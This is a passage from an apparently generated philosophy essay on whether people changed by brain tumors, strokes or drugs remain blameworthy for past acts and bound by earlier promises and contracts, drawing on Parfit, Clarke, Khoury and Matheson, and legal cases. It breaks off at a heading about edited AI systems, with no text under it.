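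The schoolteacher's history looks much like this fugue. Shoemaker's view therefore rules out the lawyer's argument but allows a better one, that the schoolteacher is the same man but the advances are no longer his own act. To assess this argument, we would have to ask which values and desires produced the advances and whether he still has any of them, but we would not have to settle whether he is the same person.

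Not everyone thinks we can set identity aside so easily. Gurba (2023), in *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?*, argues against Shoemaker and Olson that any account of our identity over time has ethical implications.

Sebo, in *Time-Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility*, concedes far more than the lawyer asks for. He supposes that each of us becomes a new agent every few seconds, so that strictly speaking no one is directly to blame for anything they did last week. He argues that we would still be responsible for most of our past in the ways that we are already responsible for other people's acts:

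- We can be *complicit* in an act if we share the intention behind it, as each member of a team of assassins does.
- We can be *indirectly responsible* if we foreseeably let it happen, for example by handing someone a gun.
- We can be *criticizable* if the act reveals a disposition that we share. If identical twins both drive home drunk and one of them kills a child, the family can fairly ask what this says about the other.
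- We can be *liable*, meaning that we have to take responsibility for the act although we had no part in it. A president may have to apologize for an earlier president's war, and someone who inherits drug money may have to give it up.

Sebo gives the example of three unfaithful husbands. The first is always half looking for an affair, and hides the one he has. The second is faithful at home but not at the bar, and he knows it. The third has an affair on his only trip to Las Vegas, is shocked at himself, and goes home and confesses. Sebo thinks the third husband has some grounds for saying "I was someone else when I did this", but that he still has some of the character that led to the affair and still has to make amends.

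The schoolteacher after his first operation is most like the man who went to Las Vegas, because he could not have foreseen what happened. He may be less open to criticism than that man, since the operation may have removed what had changed him. But he is still liable, so he should apologize to his stepdaughter and do what he can to prevent a relapse. When he later began secretly collecting pornography, he became more like a husband who covers up an affair.

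Sebo's argument doesn't show that the schoolteacher deserves blame. Sebo accepts that someone who broke completely with his past selves would be liable and perhaps open to criticism, but not blameworthy or complicit. If premise 2 were true, the recovered man would still have obligations to the girl, but the lawyer would be right that the man was not to blame.

### What follows if the plea succeeds

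Suppose a court accepted the plea. The man who made the advances would no longer exist, so the court could not punish him, and it could not fairly punish the schoolteacher for another man's conduct. The stepdaughter would have suffered a wrong, but no one would be left to blame for it.

Treatment would make no sense either if the man with the tumor was a separate person. A patient agrees to an operation because he expects it to make him better off, but this one would have ended the man's existence and given his body to somebody else. His surgeons would have needed a very good reason to do that to a patient who had come to them for help. After the relapse, they would have done it again, either to another man or to the same man a second time.

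Shoemaker observes that when a brain injury radically changes a woman's psychology, people still treat her as the owner of her car, her husband's wife and her parents' daughter. If she were a new person, she would have no claim to the car and her husband would be a widower. Few relatives who say that a patient is "not the same person" would accept any of these consequences, and many keep looking after him for years because they believe he is still their husband or father.

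The plea would not even explain why the judge was right to let the schoolteacher complete a treatment program instead of going to prison. That decision makes sense if one man did wrong, received treatment and became safe to release. If the plea is correct, the convicted man ceased to exist during surgery, and a different man, who had never committed a crime, went home.

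## Blame after recovery or lasting change

The Virginia schoolteacher made advances to his stepdaughter while a tumor was affecting him, and then he recovered. He was the same man afterwards, but it doesn't follow that he was still to blame. Other people do wrong while they are healthy and are later changed by an injury. Suppose that Frank, whose stroke made him gentle, had lost his temper five years earlier and broken his brother Joe's jaw. Frank had no excuse at the time, but now that his temper is gone, Joe may wonder whether it still makes sense to be angry with him.

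### Whether blameworthiness can fade

Many philosophers have assumed that someone who is blameworthy for an act stays blameworthy for it as long as they live. Khoury and Matheson argue against this in *Is Blameworthiness Forever?* (2018). They accept, as everyone does, that if Frank was blameworthy on the night he hit Joe, it will always be true that he was blameworthy on that night. But it doesn't follow that he will always be blameworthy, just as a woman who swims fast at 20 may be a slow swimmer at 80. They reject the view that Frank is exactly as blameworthy today as he was that night simply because he is the same person.

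We can set out their argument like this:

1. Someone can be the same person as an earlier wrongdoer without sharing any of the wrongdoer's distinctive psychology.
2. Blame attributes a flaw to a person as he is now, so it is fitting only if he has that flaw now.
3. Someone who shares none of the wrongdoer's distinctive psychology does not have the flaw.
4. Therefore someone can be the same person as an earlier wrongdoer and no longer be blameworthy for the wrong.

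They use "distinctive" for features that vary from person to person, such as a quick temper, unlike the belief that two plus two is four. Premise 1 follows from both the biological criterion and Parfit's account of identity, since neither requires a person to keep any particular trait.

Khoury and Matheson's main example is Leon, a ruthless conquistador who massacres the people of an island when he is 30. Water from a well on the island keeps him alive for another five centuries, and he changes about as quickly as anyone else. By 530 he is a moral saint who has no memory of the massacre and none of the attitudes that led to it. They find it hard to believe that he is still to blame. If he were, someone could be blameworthy for an atrocity regardless of what they are like now.

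One could reply that the saint is not the same person as the conquistador. But then Leon must have stopped being that person at some particular moment. If blame goes with identity, he was fully to blame for the massacre just before that moment and not at all just after it, although he had hardly changed.

In a second example, Brian does something wrong, and then a car accident leaves him with the mental capacities of a two-year-old. He is still the same person on both accounts of identity. Khoury and Matheson say that only a moral agent can be blameworthy, so Brian is no longer blameworthy.

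They propose that blameworthiness for a past act depends on how much of the relevant psychology remains. It can stay constant, fade slowly, or drop suddenly after something like a moral epiphany. They don't say exactly which mental states are relevant, though Khoury has suggested the ones that led to the act. Good deeds don't reduce blameworthiness by themselves, because such deeds are only evidence that someone has changed. If this is right, a stroke could suddenly reduce Frank's blameworthiness.

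### Clarke's replies

Randolph Clarke, in *Still Guilty*, argues that blameworthiness is permanent. He objects that Khoury and Matheson talk as though "Leon-530", a stage of Leon's life, could be blameworthy. Clarke holds that only people can be blameworthy, and the person here is Leon, who committed the massacre. He admits that they could avoid this confusion by asking whether Leon ever stops being blameworthy. So the objection doesn't refute their view, but it explains some of the appeal of their example, since "Leon-530" sounds like the name of someone who didn't commit the massacre.

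Clarke's more important reply is about the flaw that blame attributes to a person. Clarke considers having committed mass murder "a pretty big flaw", and Leon still has that flaw 500 years later. Brian likewise still has the flaw of having done wrong without an excuse. To rule this out, Khoury and Matheson need to say that the flaw consists of bad attitudes the person has now, and Clarke thinks this has two unacceptable consequences.

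On Khoury and Matheson's view, if death is the end of us, it is a mistake to blame Hitler now, because he no longer has any attitudes. We can say only that he was blameworthy in 1945. Clarke thinks that he is still blameworthy, and that we can hold his crimes against him without imagining that he has any attitudes today.

Second, suppose a serial rapist takes a pill that he knows will turn him into a serial murderer who is thoroughly committed to respecting other people's wishes about sex. The attitudes behind the rapes are gone, so Khoury and Matheson's view seems to imply that he is no longer responsible for them. They could reply that both kinds of crime express the same contempt for other people, which he still has, but we can change the example so that he murders for some quite different reason. They could also blame him for taking the pill, but that is not the same as blaming him for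 the rapes. The example is a serious problem for any view on which a change of attitudes is enough by itself to end responsibility.

Clarke can also explain why we hesitate to blame Leon and Brian. Blaming them might be pointless or unkind, but it could still be fitting. He borrows an example from Jules Coleman and Alexander Sarch in which a neighbor screams at ten-year-old Megan because her ball has rolled into his flowerbed. By 40 she has got over it, and it would be strange if she still felt the same resentment, but the neighbor is no less to blame for what he did.

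Praise provides another argument for his view. Clarke says that we can go on praising Harriet Tubman forever for what she did. If a firefighter rescues three children and later suffers a brain injury that makes him completely selfish, most of us would still give him credit for the rescue, although the courage and concern behind it are gone. Khoury and Matheson say that praiseworthiness can fade too, but this seems harder to accept than their claim about blame. Perhaps we are more willing to let blame lapse because it hurts the person blamed.

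### Reform, forgiveness and deserved harm

Matheson (2024), in *Blameworthiness Is Terminable*, answers Clarke's claim that blameworthiness is permanent by distinguishing between becoming blameworthy and remaining so. A bear with sharp teeth and claws is dangerous, so it makes sense to fear it, but fear no longer fits once the bear loses them. Matheson thinks Clarke assumes, without showing, that blame is different. He also points out that Clarke's claim fails if blameworthiness for even one minor wrong can shrink slightly.

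Matheson describes a woman who steals something when she is young. Later she feels guilty, apologizes, pays compensation, and reforms until stealing is no longer an option for her. Her victim forgives her. Matheson compares her with a thief who has done none of this. Blame has a characteristic sting, he says, because it implies that the act still reflects on the person. "You did wrong, but you have put it right" wouldn't sting the reformed woman, so it is hardly blame. If she still feels guilty, he thinks it is because vividly remembering the theft makes her see herself as she was then. He explains our blame of the dead in a similar way, since we think back to when they were alive and blame them as they were.

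In his reply, *Is Blameworthiness Terminable?*, Clarke accepts that blame evaluates people as they are now. But he thinks it evaluates them simply as being blameworthy now, which nothing after the act can affect. He adds that "I was guilty of that offense, but I am no longer guilty of it" sounds wrong because it can't be true. This is a good point about the word "guilty", which we often use to record what someone did, but it less clearly settles how anyone should feel about that person.

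Clarke also argues that Matheson can't make sense of forgiveness. We can forgive only people who are to blame, but on Matheson's view the apologies and reforms that give us reason to forgive also end blameworthiness. If they have already ended it, there is nothing to forgive. Matheson suggests that the victim's forgiveness may itself end blameworthiness. Clarke objects that this would let one victim decide whether it is fitting for anybody else to blame the offender.

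Khoury's *Forgiveness, Repentance, and Diachronic Blameworthiness* discusses an older version of this puzzle, in which blameworthy people seem to deserve blame rather than forgiveness. Khoury traces part of the puzzle to the assumption that people remain blameworthy as long as they exist. If blameworthiness can end sooner, a victim can recognize both that the thief was to blame and that resentment toward her is no longer fitting. Clarke says that someone who stops blaming for this reason is only correcting an error. That seems hasty, because the victim's earlier resentment wasn't an error.

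Matheson also asks what kind of blame could still fit the reformed thief, since she has paid her debts and people can trust her again. Clarke imagines someone other than the victim who knows the whole story but still intends to tell the thief what he thinks of the theft, and won't treat her as he used to until he has. This is plausible if he is the victim's husband, but a stranger who did this would seem to be holding a grudge on somebody else's behalf.

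Fazeli (2026), in *The Boundaries of Blameworthiness*, proposes that someone is blameworthy as long as they deserve to be harmed for what they did, where "harm" includes any setback to their interests. Their blameworthiness shrinks as they receive the harm they deserve, so someone who dies unpunished remains blameworthy. Fazeli argues that people's interests outlive them, so even the dead can receive deserved harm and become less blameworthy. He thinks both sides of the debate are partly wrong, because philosophers who say that blameworthiness lasts forever can't explain how it ends, and those who tie it to character or guilt have trouble explaining how the dead can be blameworthy.

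This account avoids the pill problem, because changing your attitudes is not the same as getting what you deserve. It also implies that neither Frank's stroke nor the schoolteacher's surgery would by itself reduce blame, since neither was a response to what the man had done. But the account assumes that wrongdoers deserve harm. Clarke denies that being blameworthy means deserving to suffer, and anyone who doubts that people deserve to have their interests set back will still object to the account, even with Fazeli's broader notion of harm.

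### A wrong done before the brain changed

Unlike the reformed thief, Frank has done nothing to put things right. A blood clot removed his temper, and he has never apologized to Joe. Yet Khoury and Matheson's account implies that Frank may no longer deserve much blame. It seems unfair that Joe should lose his grounds for complaint because of a change in Frank's brain that had nothing to do with Joe.

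They can soften this result, because they say that someone who reasonably appears blameworthy may have to explain himself, acknowledge the harm and express regret, and may owe compensation even if he isn't to blame. So Frank could still owe Joe a conversation and payment for his dental bills. But if Frank said that he was sorry for Joe's pain and that nobody could blame him for the punch after his stroke, the conversation would go badly, because Joe wants him to admit that he did it and had no excuse.

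Clarke's argument seems stronger, although the stroke changes what Joe can reasonably think. It would be a mistake to call Frank a violent man or refuse to be alone with him. Joe can still blame Frank for breaking his jaw and never apologizing. Because Frank can now see more clearly what he did, he has less excuse for staying silent.

Brian can't apologize or understand why anyone is angry. Severe dementia can leave real people in a similar state. Suppose a woman learns that her former business partner knowingly stole from her for years, and by then he no longer recognizes her. Her anger is based on what he really did, but it would still be cruel to shout at him. Clarke's distinction between fitting blame and blame that we should express describes her position well. She can hold back her anger without deciding that the theft is no longer his fault.

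### The schoolteacher after surgery

Both sides agree that a person can't remain blameworthy for an act unless he was blameworthy when he did it, so their dispute matters only to the extent that he was responsible in the first place. Suppose we rate blame from 0 to 100, where 100 is what a healthy man would deserve for the schoolteacher's advances to the girl. If the tumor excused the schoolteacher completely, he deserved 0 at the time and deserves 0 now. If he kept some control and deserved 40, Clarke would say that he still deserves 40 after surgery, while Khoury and Matheson would say that he deserves somewhere between 0 and 40, depending on what surgery left behind.

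He was probably more responsible for some acts than for others. He may not be to blame for what he did in the treatment program, but he is probably somewhat to blame for his advances to his stepdaughter, and perhaps more so for hiding his relapse.

To apply Khoury and Matheson's view, we need to know which flaw the surgery removed. If Joyal is right that such cases usually involve a general loss of restraint, the surgery removed most of what had gone wrong. If Burns is right that the tumor may have released urges the patient already had, he may still have those urges but now control them. It would be odd to call urges he controls the same flaw as before, since people can have urges they dislike and never act on.

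There is another reason the two views may not differ much about him. Suppose he is partly to blame because he hid his pornography when he could have asked for help. Suppose also that he hid it out of an old habit of keeping shameful things secret. The tumor didn't produce that habit, so surgery wouldn't have removed it, and Khoury and Matheson would agree with Clarke that he is still partly to blame. More generally, when a tumor explains less of someone's conduct, he deserves more blame for it and surgery is likely to change less about him.

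The views differ more sharply over the pediatrician who left the door open. If he had full control of himself and the tumor changed only his values, he was fully responsible on a theory like Harry Frankfurt's, because he endorsed what he was doing. After surgery he had his old values back. Clarke would then have to say that he remains fully to blame for the rest of his life, while Khoury and Matheson could say that he is now hardly to blame.

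Most people would probably find Clarke's answer harsh, but that may be because they think the tumor excused the pediatrician all along. We can test this by imagining a healthy man who takes a drug for fun, knowing that for a year it will make him see nothing wrong with molesting children. He molests a child, and then the drug wears off. His old values return, as the pediatrician's did, but few people would think this clears him. So when we are inclined to excuse the pediatrician, it is probably more because he wasn't to blame for his tumor than because he recovered.

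Khoury and Matheson's view also makes blame depend on whether a surgeon can operate. LEAP Legal Software's summary of a 2017 case in New South Wales describes a man who sexually abused his granddaughter after a stroke. According to the medical evidence, damage to his frontal lobes had produced his sexual interest in children and weakened his control over it. The court had to consider how far this reduced his moral culpability for offenses with a standard non-parole period of 15 years.

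Consider a man with a brain lesion and a man with a tumor who had the same desires and the same control, and did the same thing. A surgeon can remove the tumor but can't repair the dead tissue in the lesion. On Khoury and Matheson's view, only the man whose tumor is removed becomes less blameworthy. They might accept this, because he is now a better man than the other. But it is hard to see why his victim should have less to hold against him than the other victim has against the other man. The difference in recovery does matter a great deal to how dangerous each man is.

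### What he may owe if he is not to blame

Bernard Williams described a truck driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel worse than any bystander, and Williams called this feeling *agent-regret* because it is regret about something one did oneself. Other people will try to comfort him by telling him it wasn't his fault, but they would find it a little disturbing if he agreed at once and drove away cheerfully.

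The schoolteacher can reasonably feel relieved to have an explanation, but agent-regret would also be appropriate, even if the tumor excused him completely. He has more cause for it than the truck driver, who never meant to hit the child, because the schoolteacher remembers wanting to do what he did.

The schoolteacher may also feel guilty, and it would be a mistake for his friends to assure him that he has no reason to. Daniel Jacobson, whom Khoury and Matheson quote, points out that a decent person who has caused something terrible will look for ways he was at fault. Even if a philosopher stipulates that the truck driver was careful, the driver can't be certain of it. The schoolteacher likewise doesn't know exactly how much control he had, so he can reasonably ask whether he could have stopped or told someone. He might blame himself more than he deserves, but that is better than not asking.

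An apology usually involves admitting fault. If the man with the tumor was not at fault, he can't honestly apologize in that sense, but he can tell his stepdaughter that he did it, that it was wrong and that none of it was because of her. He should mention the tumor as an explanation without asking her to feel sorry for him. He should also let her decide whether she wants to hear from him.

If the tumor excused him completely, then strictly speaking she has nothing to forgive, because forgiveness is for people who were to blame. She may find this hard to accept, and she doesn't have to feel comfortable around him. If she and her mother would rather he lived somewhere else, he should respect that, and he can do so without thinking of it as a punishment.

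The case for compensation doesn't depend on blame either. Khoury and Matheson mention that someone who has benefited from a wrong may have to compensate its victims, but this hardly applies to the schoolteacher, who lost a great deal. He is more like a man who has his first seizure in a neighbor's living room and breaks a lamp. That man isn't at fault, but he would normally offer to pay, because it seems wrong to leave his neighbor with the cost. Similarly, the schoolteacher should offer to pay for counseling if the girl needs it, and as her stepfather he would have had some duty to help her whoever had harmed her. Like any recovered patient in his position, he also has to watch for signs that the tumor has returned.

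### Surgery and punishment

Gilbert and Vranic (2015), in *Paedophilia, Invasive Brain Surgery, and Punishment*, report that 38 percent of 86 patients with brain lesions in their earlier study developed disruptive changes in personality or behavior, including aggression and hypersexuality. They think a link between tumors and such changes is medically plausible, but its legal and ethical meaning is much less clear. A court that convicts someone with a tumor could let surgery replace, reduce or accompany the punishment.

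Whether recovery should reduce an offender's punishment depends partly on what the punishment is for. If the court mainly wants to protect children, a successful operation may provide most of the protection that prison would, and regular scans may provide much of the rest. If the court wants to give the offender what he deserves, the operation is no reason to shorten his sentence, because it is medical treatment that he needed anyway.

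A court may still have reason to be lenient with someone who was only partly responsible, since he deserves less punishment from the start. Clarke's view doesn't commit him to punishing such a person forever, or even at all, because he says a person can remain blameworthy after they stop deserving punishment. Khoury and Matheson don't discuss sentencing, but a natural addition to their view is that a recovered offender deserves less punishment than he did before surgery.

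All of the experts behind *Acquired Pedophilia* and 91.4 percent of the journal editors agreed that offenders with this condition should be treated somewhere they can't endanger anyone until they recover, rather than locked away. Only 77 percent of the experts agreed that such an offender can be not guilty by reason of insanity, so some of them favor treatment even for people they would not excuse on that ground. That is reasonable, because whether a man needs treatment and whether he deserves punishment are separate questions. Scarpazza, Berryessa and Focquaert (2021), in *A biopsychosocial approach to idiopathic versus acquired pedophilia*, doubt that retributive punishment is a good solution for either kind of pedophilia.

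If surgery can replace prison, a court may want to order it. Birks and Buyx, in *Punishing Intentions and Neurointerventions*, discuss mandatory treatments that act on the brain to make someone less likely to commit crimes. Some European and American jurisdictions have long given sex offenders drugs that lower testosterone, and such treatments might be cheaper and more humane than prison. According to Vallentyne's *Neurointerventions*, Birks and Buyx argue that there is always a moral reason not to force them on people, though other reasons might outweigh it.

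The schoolteacher's operations don't raise this problem acutely, because the tumor was harming him and he had gone to the hospital for help. The problem would be harder if a man had a slow-growing tumor that affected only his behavior, and he liked the way he was. A court could reasonably detain him for as long as he was dangerous. It could also tell him that an operation would probably let him go home sooner, as long as it made sure he understood the risks. But the danger he poses doesn't obviously entitle anyone to operate on him without his consent, particularly if detaining him would protect other people just as well.

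## Promises made before the change

Martin is the accountant whose frontal lobe damage turned him into a contented gambler. A year before his stroke, he promised his sister Helen $800 a month toward her rent for as long as she needed it. Helen has multiple sclerosis and can't work full-time. Three months after the stroke, Martin stops paying. He remembers the promise clearly, but he now thinks people should take their chances in life, and he would rather bet the money.

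Whether Martin is to blame for a bet depends partly on what he was like when he placed it. Promises work differently, because people make them partly to settle what they will do if they later want something else. If Martin had owed the money only for as long as he felt like paying, he would only have been predicting his feelings, and Helen could not have relied on that to sign a lease. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on promises says that we must keep the promises we make, even though we don't have to make them.

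Philosophers disagree about where this obligation comes from. On normative power theories, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, people have the power to bind themselves directly by promising, and Martin used it while he was well. On expectation theories, the obligation comes from what the promise led the other person to expect. Helen still expects the money and still has the lease. On both kinds of theory, the obligation doesn't depend on whether Martin still cares about her rent.

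### Cancelled, excused or released

Someone who says that we can't hold Martin to his promise might mean any of these:

- The promise no longer binds him, so he owes Helen nothing and has nothing to apologize for.
- He has an excuse for breaking it. He still owes the money but is less to blame, or not to blame at all, for failing to pay.
- Helen should release him. He owes the money until she does, but it would be wrong or ungenerous of her to insist on it.

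The difference matters in practice if a court puts Martin's wife in charge of his money. If the promise no longer binds him, paying Helen would be giving his money away. If he merely has an excuse for not paying, his wife should keep paying and make up the months he missed. If Helen ought to release him, his wife can ask her to, but should pay in the meantime.

The promise would end if Helen died, or if she recovered and no longer needed help. If the stroke had left Martin without a job or savings, he could not owe her monthly payments he was unable to make. But he has the money. The stroke changed how much he cares about paying, and a promise is supposed to guard against that kind of change. He could object that he never meant the promise to cover a case like this. He probably never thought about strokes, but if Helen had asked him at the time whether the payments would stop if he became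 selfish, he would surely have said no.

An excuse is more plausible, at least for some patients. If Martin were like EVR, who could say what people ought to do but couldn't manage his own affairs, the missed payments might hardly be his fault. Since Martin has kept his self-control, his excuse would have to be that his new values are not his own. Even if that excuse succeeds, it applies only to payments he has already missed and doesn't permit him to miss the next one.

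Only Helen can release him from the promise. She would have a good reason to do so if the payments left him unable to afford his own care, but his wanting to bet the money isn't one. She might still let him off because she is tired of arguing, and that would be kind of her, but he can't treat the promise as over just because he thinks she should release him.

### The Russian and his wife

The nobleman who loses his youthful ideals in one of Tobia's experiments comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian socialist will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. Because he knows his ideals may fade, he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise not to consent, even if he later begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential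 to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that her husband is "only his corrupted later self". She promises. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document and says he releases her from her promise.

Normally the person who received a promise can waive it. Parfit compares this with a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. But a person may be unable to waive a promise when something clouds his judgment. If you promise a friend never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs, his begging doesn't release you, because he is addicted. While the Sirens sang, Odysseus could not release his crew from their promise to keep him tied to the mast.

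But the Russian's judgment is unimpaired in middle age, so Parfit thinks the wife can regard herself as still bound only if the man asking is, in some sense, not the man she promised. She may feel that she promised the young man she married, and that he is gone. Nobody could then release her from the promise, just as nobody can release a person who promised someone now dead to help his children.

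Parfit also discusses people who change after making a promise, like Martin. He finds it plausible that a commitment weakens as the person who made it becomes less psychologically connected to his earlier self. Someone can make a promise that still holds after its recipient changes by promising to help "you, and all of your later selves". It is less clear that people can promise on behalf of their own later selves, because they can commit only themselves.

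This does less to release Martin from his promise than he might hope. His stroke destroyed some of his values, but most of his memories, beliefs and habits survived. Twenty ordinary years would probably weaken his connections to his earlier self more than the stroke did, so if the stroke weakens his obligation to keep his promise to Helen, aging should also weaken most people's obligation to repay their mortgages. Parfit also considers the worry that talk of successive selves makes it too easy to escape commitments. He replies that a man who says only his past self robbed the bank this morning is not being sincere, and that other people can more plausibly tell him "It was you".

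### Objections to treating him as someone else

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, accepts for the sake of argument that people can bind only themselves and that only the person who received a promise can waive it. He argues that Parfit applies the rule about waiving but breaks the rule about binding. If the middle-aged landowner is someone else, the young man had no right to give away the estates, because he could give away only what he himself would inherit, and he no longer existed when the landowner inherited them.

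The wife has changed too. Some twenty years have passed, and Parfit says he remembers little of his own life twenty years before he wrote the book. If that much time can make the husband a new person, it may well have done the same to the wife, and the new wife never promised anything. Beck considers the reply that she has changed less and so is still partly bound. But her husband has not lost all his memories, projects and traits either, so he should still be partly entitled to release her. Beck says it is "anybody's guess" whether the two cancel out.

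He adds that marriage also rests on a promise. If the young man's change of ideals counts as his death, the woman is a widow and can't give or refuse the consent that the document requires from a wife.

Parfit has a partial answer. He says that losing one's ideals is like death only in certain ways, which would let the couple stay married. But he then needs a reason why the change counts as a death when the husband tries to waive her promise and not when he inherits the land. His main reason is that the wife sees it this way, since she loves the young man and not the cynic he became. This explains well why she would feel disloyal if she gave in, but it is a weaker reason to think that her husband has lost his say over his own property.

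The young man could have avoided much of the difficulty by promising the land to the peasants. Only they could then have waived the promise, so he could not have escaped it by becoming a cynic. Martin made his promise to Helen, so only she can waive it. We don't need to think of him as two people to explain why his change of mind doesn't settle whether he is still bound by it.

### Capacity when a contract is made and capacity lost later

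Contract law treats incapacity at the time of an agreement differently from incapacity that comes later. Under the general English rule, as Lady Hale states it in the UK Supreme Court's *Dunhill v Burgin* (2014), a contract made by someone who lacks mental capacity is valid unless the other party knew, or ought to have known, about the incapacity. In that case the contract is voidable, meaning that the person who lacked capacity can cancel it. The rule comes from *Imperial Loan Co v Stone*, an 1892 case about a man who had guaranteed a debt while insane.

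Capacity in English law also depends on the decision or activity in question, so someone may be able to manage some of their affairs and not others. Ms. Dunhill suffered a severe head injury when a motorcycle hit her, and she settled her claim for £12,500. Her later advisers thought it could be worth over £2 million, and even the other side estimated about £800,000. The Supreme Court held that she had lacked the capacity to conduct the claim. The settlement did not bind her because a special rule requires a judge to approve settlements by people who lack that capacity. Under the ordinary rule it would have bound her, because nobody suggested that the motorcyclist knew or should have known about her incapacity.

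A later loss of capacity usually leaves a contract in place. Mental Health Law Online's *Blankley v Central Manchester and Manchester Children's University Hospitals NHS Trust* reproduces the judge's reasons in a case about Diann Blankley, who sued after suffering brain damage in a hospital. She recovered enough capacity to sign a fee agreement with her solicitors in July 2005, but had lost it again by February 2007. Mr. Justice Phillips rejected the hospital trust's argument that this loss ended the agreement and so freed the trust from paying for the solicitors' later work. He reasoned that even a contract made without capacity isn't automatically void, so losing capacity afterwards can't automatically end one. Her solicitors lost their authority to act for her while she was incapable, but regained it once somebody could instruct them on her behalf.

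The Court of Appeal agreed in *Blankley* in 2015, reasoning that her incapacity caused only a short delay and did not make the contract impossible to carry out, and that both sides must have foreseen that she might relapse.

Helen could not use these cases to sue Martin, because English and American courts rarely enforce a promise to make gifts. But the cases support the same distinction between a promise and the ability to carry it out. If Martin lost the capacity to handle money, someone else could pay his debts for him, but he would still owe them. Martin has not lost that capacity, and a change in what someone values isn't a ground for ending a contract, because people could then get out of their loans whenever their values changed.

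### Debts from compulsive gambling

A patient who borrows money to gamble while taking a dopamine agonist promises to repay it during the change, not before. The *Psychiatric News* article "Do Dopamine Agonists Spark Gambling Compulsion?" describes George, a 63-year-old with Parkinson's disease who used to visit casinos about four times a year and never went over his limit. On the drug, he felt driven to gamble every few days, and the urge persisted when he "logically knew it was time to quit".

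Suppose George had borrowed $5,000 from a bank. He would have understood what a loan was and that he had to repay it, so he could not get out of the contract by claiming otherwise. But under American law he could argue that mental illness left him unable to act reasonably in relation to the loan and that the bank had reason to know. LexPlug's *Farnum v. Silvano* summarizes the test that makes a contract voidable on those grounds. Casebriefs' *Ortelere v. Teachers’ Retirement Bd* describes a 1969 case in which New York's highest court took this approach. After a nervous breakdown, a teacher chose the largest possible pension for her own lifetime, which left nothing for her husband after she died, though he had quit his job to care for her.

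This second test fits George's case well, because he kept his understanding and lost some of his control. But his bank would normally see only an application from a man with a steady income and have no reason to know about his loss of control, so he would have to repay the loan. George would have a much stronger claim against his brother-in-law if the brother-in-law knew about the drug, had watched him lose for months and lent him the money anyway at a high interest rate.

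A lender who knew of a borrower's incapacity may also sell the debt to a company that is unaware of it. The American Law Institute's *The Institute in the Courts* (2017) reports an Alaskan case in which a homeowner said that strong pain medication had left him incapable when he took out his mortgage. The court held that incapacity would make the contract voidable rather than void. The claim didn't help him, because the company that now held the loan had acquired it without knowing of the alleged incapacity.

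The rule seems harsh on patients, but the bank lent $5,000 and was not at fault either. George may deserve little blame for borrowing the money and still owe it. Emma told the BBC, according to hirado.hu, that her family will be in debt for years. A lender who hears a story like hers has a good reason to freeze the interest or write off part of the debt, which would be a partial release. If the manufacturer or doctor failed to warn her, she may also be able to recover some of the money from them, which is fairer than leaving the loss with the lender.

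### Handing over control before starting a drug

A patient who knows about the risk can try to prevent such debts. A man who wrote to The Spokesman-Review's *People's Pharmacy* in March 2026 was taking pramipexole for restless legs and had almost maxed out his credit cards. His doctor had told him that a drug he was taking could cause an addiction, but he "really couldn't believe it would happen" to him. Precautions are easiest to take before the first pill, even if the patient doubts that he will need them.

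Ruth, the sailing club treasurer with Parkinson's disease, might move her savings into an account that needs her husband's signature as well as hers. She tells him, "If I ask for this money while I'm on pramipexole, say no unless you know what it's for." Eight months later she asks for $3,000, won't explain why, and says the old agreement is off.

Ruth's husband can treat her request like the plea for cigarettes, since she expected the drug to affect her judgment and so asked him to refuse. But people on these drugs also have ordinary reasons to want money, some of them private. It would help if Ruth had also named someone else to decide, such as a friend who could hear her reasons in confidence, and had agreed to tell her neurologist about any dispute. A waiting period alone wouldn't be enough, because her urge to gamble could easily outlast it.

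The law gives such arrangements limited support. Under an old English rule, which the Court of Appeal cited in Blankley's case, an agent's authority ends when the person who gave it loses capacity, even if it was granted as irrevocable. Lawmakers have since created lasting powers of attorney, which survive incapacity. But Ruth will probably keep her legal capacity while she gambles, so she could revoke the power. The joint account is more useful because the bank won't pay out on her signature alone.

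### Dworkin and Dresser

Arguments about whether earlier wishes should override later ones have mostly been about dementia. Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, defends what he calls precedent autonomy, the right of competent people to decide how others will treat them once they are no longer competent. He argues that we respect people's choices because this lets them shape their lives by their own values. We don't do so only because they know what is good for them, since we also let them smoke when they themselves think it's a mistake. A person with severe dementia can no longer shape their life by their own values, but the person who wrote the earlier instructions could, and writing them was part of doing so.

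Dworkin tests this with a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. If the man is competent when he needs blood and decides he wants to live, Dworkin thinks doctors should give it to him. If the accident has left him deranged and he asks for blood, Dworkin thinks giving it would violate his autonomy, at least if he would recover and be appalled. Dworkin argues that later regret isn't all that matters, because the competent man might be just as appalled the next day, and doctors should still do as he asks. The difference must be that only the competent man was able to change his mind.

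Dworkin admits that this has "austere consequences". It means that if a patient signed a document years ago saying that he should not be kept alive if he became demented, his autonomy now requires others to refuse him life-saving treatment even when he pleads for it. They may have humane reasons to treat him anyway, but they would be overriding his autonomy.

Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, objects to giving past instructions so much power. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argues that when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives, others should sometimes disregard directives that would hasten their deaths. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she appeals to the shortcomings of deciding in advance and to our duty to protect people living with disabilities. People who sign these directives, for example, have never had dementia. Dworkin grants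 that they are poor judges of what will be good for them in a situation they haven't experienced, but he thinks the right to shape one's life doesn't depend on judging well. That is a reasonable answer on behalf of the person who signed, but it is less convincing when the patient now enjoys her days and has no idea what the document was for.

Dworkin thinks autonomy depends on a person's *general* ability to run her life by her values, and he distinguishes losing that ability from giving in to a great temptation. Ruth still has that ability in most of her life, so under his theory her demand for the money would count as a genuine change of mind and her husband would have to give in. English law's approach of judging capacity one decision at a time fits her better, because she may be able to choose her doctors but unable to decide sensibly about a casino. Dresser's worry has little force here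 because Ruth loses little by waiting for $3,000 and can take back control of her money once she is off the drug and the urges have faded.

If Martin had signed a similar arrangement before his stroke, his wife would have good reason to enforce it in the first months, while nobody knew whether he would recover. She would have much less reason after twenty years, when it would still restrict how he spent his own earnings even though he had signed it when his values were different. He might fairly ask her to cancel it, but he would still have to ask Helen about the rent.

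## Edited AI systems and commitments made before the edit

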